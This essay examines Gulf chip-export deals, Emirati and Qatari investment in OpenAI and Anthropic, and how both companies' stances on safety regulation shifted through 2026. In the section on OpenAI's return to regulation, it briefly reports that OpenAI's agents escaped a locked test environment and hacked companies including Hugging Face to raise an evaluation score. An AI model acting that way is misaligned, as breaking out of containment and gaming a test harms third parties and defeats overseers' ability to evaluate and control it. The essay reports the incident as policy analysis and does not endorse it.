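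OpenAI could gain from chip exports to the UAE in two ways, through a campus in Abu Dhabi and through Emirati money for its US sites. If the US government stopped the exports, the UAE would have less investment at home to match in the US, and OpenAI could also lose funding for sites in Texas or Ohio. OpenAI therefore has a direct financial interest in US export policy.

### What had been licensed and built

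The agreement didn't include any licenses, and American officials used the licenses as leverage to get the promised investment. According to press reports, the Department of Commerce issued the first ones in October 2025, five months after the announcement, once the UAE had set out concrete plans to invest in the United States. Those licenses covered American companies' projects but not G42. In November 2025, the department let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, they would use roughly 70 megawatts, about a third of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told TradeArabia that the company would continue to match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE.

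The department went much further on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a license. It also covers G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX isn't on the list, but the department said it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving the fund.

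Licensing requirements still apply to everyone else. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, points out that the rule only widens the exceptions for named recipients, although press reports had suggested that it removed the requirements. Companies must apply to join the list, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Lutnick therefore has a say in which developers can easily get chips in Abu Dhabi, and he reportedly had a say over the power at PORTS-Pike too.

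OpenAI's approval has no end date, but G42's and Core42's approvals expire on April 6, 2027, unless the department decides otherwise. By then they must either become American companies or apply again. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every user of the chips have approval. If G42 lost its approval while it still owned or ran part of Stargate UAE, new chips for the site could therefore need a license even though OpenAI was still approved.

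The government can also quickly change which companies have license-free access. Export rules like this one are exempt from the usual requirements for public comment and a delayed start, so the rule took effect the day the department released it. A later rule could presumably remove a company just as fast. OpenAI's license-free access is therefore convenient but not secure, and the company has more to lose as more of the campus opens.

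Construction is harder to follow than the licenses. A photo caption in Fortune (2026) still described the UAE's largest data center as under construction in June. It isn't clear whether Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts will be ready in 2026 as planned.

### Chips, surveillance and the Trump family

One objection to the Gulf deals is that the chips could help China. Someone could ship the hardware there, or a Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has military ties with China, and Jimmy Goodrich, a technology analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), expected the Gulf states to keep hedging between the United States and China. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University called it "very difficult to guarantee" that the technology would stay in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

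David Sacks replied for the administration that modern server racks weigh around two tons and that an inspector could simply count them. Counting racks would help detect stolen hardware, but it doesn't reveal who is using them over the internet. The United States relies mostly on the data center's own checks for that. G42 says it runs its chips under a compliance system that the Department of Commerce has approved. The department has an export control officer in the UAE and cites the country's commitment to preventing diversion as a reason for the July 2026 easing.

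American officials also worried about losing data centers to the Gulf. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes an unnamed official as saying that the most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE. The matching investments partly address this worry, since the UAE has to support as much capacity in the United States. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) says the test is whether Trump used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks. The administration used its leverage to get investment by delaying licenses. It is less clear whether it got equally strong security terms, because the details aren't public.

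Another concern is how the UAE's own government might use AI. Emirati law bans political parties, and critics of the government can face life in prison. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 out of 100. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times exposed in 2019 as an Emirati surveillance tool. A researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital spying, linked the app to Sheikh Tahnoon through G42. A G42 engineer later told Wired that AI had analyzed the app's calls and messages for suspicious activity. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

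The official case for easing export controls on the UAE is mostly about security. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for the American war against Iran. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, also describes the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy toward Iran. Security may be a good reason to arm an ally, but it doesn't address the concern about surveillance. The new rule even made it easier for Emirati agencies to buy some items that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons.

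Abu Dhabi's investors also do business with the president's family. In 2025, MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token worth one dollar. Its issuer, World Liberty Financial, has ties to the Trump family. The company holds a dollar of reserves for each token and can earn interest on those reserves. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

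An investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon also reportedly bought 49% of World Liberty itself, days before Trump's 2025 inauguration. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a republished CNBC article, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said Trump made $263 million from a related deal, and that she called the July 2026 rule "corrupt". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has said its deal was unrelated to chips. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the family's business had influenced it, but this is weak reassurance because nobody would write such a motive into a regulation. The UAE also gave the administration military help and large investments, and either could explain the rule.

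These family ties affect developers indirectly. A company that campaigned against sending chips to Abu Dhabi would be opposing a partner of the president's family and, if MGX held its shares, one of its own investors. An executive might reasonably worry that the family's business affected policy, even if it did not.

### Amodei's memo

In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, then worth more than $1 billion. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, whose founders had the right to reject investors, ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares, so Abu Dhabi state money was invested in Anthropic before the company itself sought any.

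In October 2024, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In July 2025, he told employees in a message obtained by Wired that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

His main reason was the amount of money on offer. According to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it. His rivals were already accepting Gulf money, which he called a race to the bottom. He would have preferred that no developer take it, but Anthropic couldn't enforce that alone.

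He also listed the downsides. The money would enrich dictators, and he wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports. He expected critics to call Anthropic hypocritical, but dismissed this as a "Comms Headache". The risk most relevant to influence was that investors could gain "soft power" through the implied promise of joining future rounds, which might make it harder for Anthropic to refuse other requests. He also worried that the largest investments might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to some of those requests.

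Amodei responded by seeking only "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" investments. He distinguished these from letting Gulf governments host large AI training sites, which Anthropic opposed. He thought a government with a huge data center on its territory would have some control over the technology, whereas a shareholder would gain financially if Anthropic succeeded.

This distinction makes sense, but a fund with no board seat or voting rights still has the soft power Amodei described, because it can refuse to invest again. His memo is good evidence that he expected the money to put pressure on Anthropic, but he wrote it before the investments, so it can't show whether Anthropic later gave in.

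### What the Gulf funds bought

Qatar's fund invested first, and MGX joined two later rounds.

| Date | Gulf investor | Size of the whole round | Anthropic's valuation | The fund's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | QIA | $13 billion | $183 billion | Undisclosed, though Anthropic called QIA a "significant" investor |
| February 2026 | MGX | $30 billion | $380 billion | Reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars |
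| May 2026 | MGX | $65 billion | $965 billion | Undisclosed |

The description of QIA comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The estimate of MGX's February investment comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which appeared just before Anthropic announced the round. If MGX put in less than $1 billion, it got less than 0.3% of the company. Its purchase in May would have added to that. But even The Intercept, which is very critical of the investment, says the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

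Shareholders can't easily outvote Anthropic's founders either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. The funds may have negotiated side agreements, such as rights to information, but nothing public suggests they have a veto or a board seat.

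Amodei was right that the money would enrich its owners. Every $100 million that QIA invested in September 2025 would have been worth about $450 million by the following May, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in the two later rounds. It is much less clear whether Anthropic needed Gulf money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, though Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 that revenue would grow so fast. Anthropic does have a use for the cash. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its future leases for computing and infrastructure total $417 billion, but a few hundred million dollars from MGX would cover very little of that.

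The soft power Amodei described should also have weakened since Anthropic listed its shares in November. The company can now raise money from the public, so it depends less on any one fund joining the next round. The risk was probably highest between July 2025, when Anthropic began looking for Gulf money, and its last private round in May 2026.

Abu Dhabi may also be a customer of Anthropic. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX have set up their systems so that employees can use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic declined to comment for the article. Use by office staff is ordinary business and shouldn't give Abu Dhabi much leverage. Anthropic has no data center in the UAE comparable to Stargate UAE, so it lacks OpenAI's most binding tie to the country.

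MGX also doesn't seem to have punished Anthropic for falling out with Washington. It joined the May 2026 round less than three months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a post quoted by The National (2026), MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's safety research, among other things. Investors usually say such things, but the investment itself suggests that Abu Dhabi's friendship with Trump didn't stop it from investing in a company he was fighting.

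### Chip exports before and after the money

OpenAI had ties to the Gulf well before Stargate UAE, so it is hard to find a time when it had no reason to favor the region. It announced a partnership with G42 in October 2023, and MGX bought OpenAI shares a year later. OpenAI's clearest statement on chip exports before Stargate UAE came in March 2025, in a submission to the White House science office. OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden rule's country tiers but let more countries into the top one if they committed to using AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom.

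The UAE would struggle to meet that standard. Two months later, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE as the first project in a program "rooted in democratic values", without explaining how an absolute monarchy fits that description. OpenAI seems to have stretched its principle to allow the deal. The chance to get a gigawatt of computing power, with the president's support, explains the change better than MGX's shareholding alone, because MGX had already been a shareholder for months when OpenAI proposed the stricter standard.

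In April 2025, Anthropic supported the Biden rule on chip exports and asked for a lower limit on how many chips middle-tier countries, including the UAE, could buy without a license. It accepted that these countries could get more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic then opposed the Gulf deals that Trump made in May.

Anthropic's public comments were more diplomatic. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* quotes co-founder Jack Clark as seeing a case for putting American chips in data centers around the world, but warning that AI could become an extremely powerful technology with military uses. Opposing the deals may have hurt Anthropic, since Altman and Musk accompanied Trump on his Gulf tour and Amodei did not.

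After QIA invested, Anthropic still wanted strict controls on chips for China, but its view of the Gulf seems to have softened. In July 2025, Amodei had opposed both Gulf training sites and chip sales to China, citing the danger of handing AI infrastructure to authoritarian governments. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that undemocratic governments other than China's might seize large data centers on their territory and use the AI inside. He called this a risk to keep in mind but said China worried him more.

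Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper called for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, but focused on China. The Intercept criticized it for not mentioning that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look cynical. When the administration eased controls on the UAE that July, ChinaTechNews reported criticism from Warren and other Senate Democrats but none from Anthropic.

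This could be the effect of Gulf money, but it has other plausible causes. By 2026 the administration had scrapped the Biden rule and made its deals, so Anthropic had little chance of stopping them. The administration was also allowing Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China, which would worry Anthropic more than chips in data centers run by Microsoft or Oracle. Amodei also ranked the Gulf below China as a concern before MGX invested, though QIA had already invested by then and Anthropic was presumably hoping for more Gulf money.

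The funding probably didn't change either developer's basic position on chip exports. OpenAI supported more exports to the Gulf before and after Stargate UAE, and Anthropic never endorsed the Gulf training sites it had opposed. But Anthropic did drop its objection to taking Gulf state money, and Amodei said this was because it needed capital. This is the clearest case here of financing changing a developer's policy. The money may also have made Anthropic quieter about the Gulf, as Amodei had feared, though there is little evidence of this.

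Anthropic was not on the July 2026 list of American companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a license. It may not have asked to be, since it can rent computing there from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Qatar could be a bigger test. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal with Qatar to export advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal covers 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for data centers in Qatar that American companies will own (Morningstar, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, 2026). If Anthropic trained its models at one of those sites, it would be doing what it opposed in 2025, in a country whose sovereign fund owns shares in Anthropic.

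## OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on safety regulation

In 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI later announced Stargate at the White House, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The company may have come to need the government's help with land and power, and so stopped asking for rules that the new administration disliked.

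Anthropic is the best available comparison with OpenAI. It faced the same president and also wanted a lot of computing power, but got most of that power from private suppliers, without a launch at the White House.

If a developer fears losing government support, its position on safety regulation should shift when the government changes. Huge computing bills could also weaken its support for regulation, because a company that needs revenue to pay them may resist anything that delays its products, whichever government is in power.

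The main positions and computing commitments line up as follows.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Anthropic's position | Computing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Asks Congress for a licensing agency | Asks for mandatory safety tests before release | OpenAI relies on Microsoft |
| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047, a California safety bill | Says the bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs | OpenAI has added Oracle as a supplier |
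| January 2025 | | | OpenAI announces Stargate |
| March 2025 | Asks for relief from state AI laws | Asks for government testing of models | |
| May–June 2025 | Calls pre-release approval "disastrous" | Opposes a ban on state AI laws | OpenAI announces Stargate UAE |
| September–November 2025 | Calls for shared standards among developers | Endorses SB 53, a milder California law | OpenAI's $300 billion Oracle contract becomes public. Anthropic signs large deals with Google, Fluidstack and Microsoft |
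| February 2026 | | Drops its promise to stop training if safeguards aren't ready | |
| August–September 2026 | Asks for mandatory national safety rules | Proposes slowing AI development | OpenAI leases 8 gigawatts in Ohio |
| November 2026 | Proposes limits on how capable AI may become | Proposes a law with speed limits | Anthropic discloses $895 billion of future spending |

### OpenAI's views before Stargate

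On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangers such as a model copying itself, and audits by independent experts. A week later, he and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that July and called for requiring new models to pass safety tests before release.

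However, Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself. Altman's testimony may therefore overstate how much regulation OpenAI would have accepted in 2023. If so, comparing the company's later positions with that testimony would exaggerate how much its support for regulation softened.

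California was a better test of the companies' positions because it came close to enacting a strict law, SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government, rather than individual states, should set rules for frontier AI.

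Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected to letting the state act against a developer before any harm had happened. Legislators changed much of what the company disliked. On August 21, the same date as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he said he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

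OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a binding safety law, and argued against state regulation five months before Stargate was announced. A company's need for outside money doesn't predict which side it took on the bill. Google and Meta also opposed it, although they could pay for data centers out of advertising profits. Elon Musk supported it while his company xAI was building a huge data center in Memphis.

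OpenAI already wanted infrastructure before January 2025. It was planning a supercomputer with Microsoft in early 2024, and Altman argued in the Washington Post that July that America had to build far more data centers and power plants to stay ahead of China. The cost of computing may therefore already have made him warier of regulation. But dependence on officials is a poor explanation for what OpenAI did in 2024. The federal government was giving the company no support that it could withdraw, and opposing a California bill did little to please President Biden, who had signed an order requiring developers to report safety tests.

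### The 2025 submissions

In early 2025, the White House science office asked for ideas for an AI action plan. In its March 13 submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement in which developers would work with federal experts on testing and, in return, get relief from state rules on frontier models, a form of preemption. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned that complying with them would help Chinese competitors. In the same submission, it asked for faster permits and special economic zones for AI infrastructure.

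Anthropic also asked for faster permits in its submission a week earlier. It called for an extra 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, about five times the planned size of the PORTS-Pike campus. But it didn't ask the government to override state laws, and it wanted federal agencies to develop their own ability to test models for national security risks. Both companies asked the Trump administration for electricity, but only OpenAI offered it a policy that deregulators would welcome.

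Altman went further in May, at a Senate hearing on competition with China. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a system of prior government approval, he said it would be "disastrous." He said he favored a light-touch federal framework and couldn't see how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of state rules. His argument for overriding state rules was not new, but his outright rejection of prior approval, which came after Stargate was announced, was a change from his position in 2023.

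The timing can't show that Stargate caused the shift, because two other events happened the day before Stargate was announced on January 21. Trump took office on January 20 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models and apparently cost much less to develop. A developer that wanted to sound useful to Trump, worried about Chinese rivals, or needed permits would have moved in the same direction in the following months even without Stargate.

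In its own March 2025 submission, Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI, although it had no part in Stargate. The request could evidently appeal to a large developer under the new administration even if the president had not endorsed its data centers.

Anthropic's support for regulation in 2025 shows that the new political climate didn't determine developers' positions either. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, criticized the moratorium in the New York Times on June 5 and called for a national transparency law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees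 who raise concerns.

OpenAI was less supportive of SB 53 than it later suggested. In August 2025, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had agreed to federal testing or signed the European Union's code of practice. A year later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported".

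Stargate may well have made Altman's statements in 2025 more forceful, because it gave him a friendly relationship with Trump to protect. But OpenAI was already arguing against state regulation at least five months before Stargate, and Google made similar arguments. Infrastructure might therefore explain only a fairly small part of the change, namely Altman's move from wanting government approval for new models to rejecting it, and perhaps how enthusiastically he did so.

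### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic kept to its positions on legislation more consistently than to its promises about its own conduct. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. If a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were.

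On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that promise. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Some numerical thresholds remain. According to SmarterX, the threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

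Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. In 2023 the company had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, but Congress had passed none. Anthropic was also in the worst week of its dispute with the Pentagon, so it is hard to tell whether the dispute affected the timing.

The timing of the revision is also consistent with financial pressure. In October and November 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, announced $50 billion of data centers with Fluidstack, and committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. It raised $30 billion from investors less than two weeks before it revised the policy. A promise to stop training is risky for a company with fixed computing bills, because a competitor could take its customers during the pause.

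Amodei described that danger in February 2026, when an interviewer asked him if Anthropic was buying too little computing. He said a developer could go bankrupt if it bought computing to match expected revenue and that revenue arrived even a year late (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Kaplan's explanation is hard to separate from the financial one, since falling behind competitors matters partly because the company has computing bills to pay. No public evidence shows that lenders or suppliers asked for the change. Still, this is the clearest case of either developer weakening a safety commitment soon after taking on large computing obligations, and it happened at the company with fewer government-backed projects. If financing influenced the change, it did so through the need for revenue rather than through government officials.

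### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's commitments have grown a lot since then. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic disclosed in early November is conditional or can be terminated. The remaining amount, roughly $680 billion, is firmer. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

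A week later, an amended filing put Anthropic's total compute commitments at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, which would not quite cover that year's payments even if the company had no other expenses. The filing projects $451.6 billion in payments by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, so revenue has to keep growing.

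These debts are owed to suppliers, so a government can't demand repayment. But it can interrupt the sales that pay for them, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Despite its large bills, Anthropic asked for stricter laws in 2026 than it had ever supported before, which suggests that such bills don't reliably make developers oppose regulation.

### OpenAI's return to regulation

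OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Its April 2026 policy paper, which proposed a public wealth fund, also favored audits and incident reporting. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had often clashed with OpenAI, calling the paper a "real improvement". Calvin also pointed out that OpenAI executives were backing a political group that lobbied for industry-friendly rules.

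The heads of the leading developers set out their views in writing that summer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that governments should regulate the most advanced models soon.

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a security evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed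 a letter that month in favor of pacing AI development.

On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety regulation, including testing, independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane wrote that Congress should act before adjourning and that states should keep passing laws until Congress acted. He hoped states would settle on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI had requested nearly the opposite in March 2025, when it wanted protection from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

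Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsements came after all four bills had passed the legislature, so they could affect only whether Newsom signed them. One bill would set screening rules for companies that make synthetic DNA, and another covers children's use of companion chatbots. The other two, which bear directly on frontier developers, would set up a system for approving independent safety assessors and require AI auditors to register with the state.

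OpenAI's change of position is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was deferring to the administration to protect its data centers. It had signed its Ohio lease the month before, and most of the campus still needed power plants that the Department of Commerce was arranging. Trump said no regulation was needed, which Noah (2026) recounts with some scorn in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, told CBS News that safety was up to developers and said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

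Altman put his support for regulation in writing by mid-July, when it was still undecided who would get the Ohio power. OpenAI became more forceful after it had the lease and Lutnick had less discretion over the power, so someone who still believes in that kind of influence could argue that the company had held back until then. But the accident in July, pressure from employees and the company's own research findings are simpler explanations for the change in tone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writing in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

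### The pacing proposals

A few days after Lehane's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable group of agents could cause enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

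His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, since competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves.
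3. The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify one.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk responded favorably to the call. Hassabis also backed it. The heads of four rival developers were now on the same side, though their companies had very different ties to the government. Google could pay for much of its own computing, OpenAI was waiting for federal help in Ohio, and Anthropic had spent much of the year in a dispute with the Pentagon.

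The White House responded with a milder measure, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump and six AI companies signed it on September 29, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Developers that wanted to please the president could have treated the matter as settled.

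Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each developer, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also get the power to block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Amodei still rejected a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would deprive people of AI's benefits, and could let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first.

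Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's version on the same day, November 30. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

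Brockman and Altman had endorsed a similar idea in May 2023, so the November proposal partly returned OpenAI to its position before Stargate. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, had also raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. Infrastructure deals may have pushed OpenAI away from these ideas in 2025, but if so, it has since returned to them.

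The two companies still differ on some points. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't think obeying it should protect a developer from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI welcomes state laws mainly as a substitute until Congress acts. A federal bill could reopen that disagreement, especially if it combined preemption of state laws with safety rules that both companies like.

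### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a report by Axios. In October 2025, he had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In this view, strict rules benefit the leading developers because they can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't, and because they would have regular contact with the officials who enforce the rules.

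In September 2026, he suggested instead that the companies slow down on their own if they were worried, and ask for nothing in return. He thought product liability should discipline developers, rather than a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Developers would then pay for harm their models caused, and start-ups wouldn't need permission to compete.

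In response to the 2025 accusation, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 spares companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and that many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups. In his November essay he agreed that liability should stay, but argued that it isn't enough alone. This seems right for the worst risks, because a developer that caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage could go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't fully deter it.

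Lehane answers that national rules should apply only to the few well-resourced labs at the frontier. He also argues that those labs largely write their own rules today, so public standards would take power away from them.

Exempting small companies solves only part of the problem, because a company about to reach the frontier would face the full set of rules just as it became a threat to the leaders. A limit on the pace of AI development could also preserve the existing ranking, since a developer in fourth place can't catch up if nobody may go faster than the limit. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Noah similarly wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design.

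Anthropic's lead also gives it a reason to oppose delay, since a leader gains the most from racing ahead and so gives up the most by waiting. Whether the proposals count as regulatory capture depends on details that neither company has settled, such as who sets the limits and whether a challenger can get the same approvals on the same terms. Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws is hard to explain as capture, since a company that had captured a federal regulator would want that regulator's rules to be final.

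Sacks's accusation also depends on the government giving developers the rules they ask for, which the administration was refusing to do in late 2026. It had helped these companies with permits, export approvals and power, yet they still publicly demanded laws it opposed. If the administration expected this help to bring agreement on safety regulation, it had little success.

### What the proposals would cost

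ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate AI. When regulation isn't about to pass, a developer can look responsible by asking for it without changing its own plans. Actions that a company takes alone are better evidence of its position on safety.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive phase of training. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as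 long, so Anthropic is accepting only a small part of that delay until its competitors have to wait too.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing and other purchases over 12 months, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. It would have to pay most of that during a delay, but it could still use the chips to serve customers or run safety research. The larger cost is the revenue lost by launching later. If the next model would raise revenue by 20%, a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.6 billion at the current rate of $68 billion a year, or a little over 2% of annual revenue. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November, so it can afford that. The delay would cost far more if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime and didn't come back.

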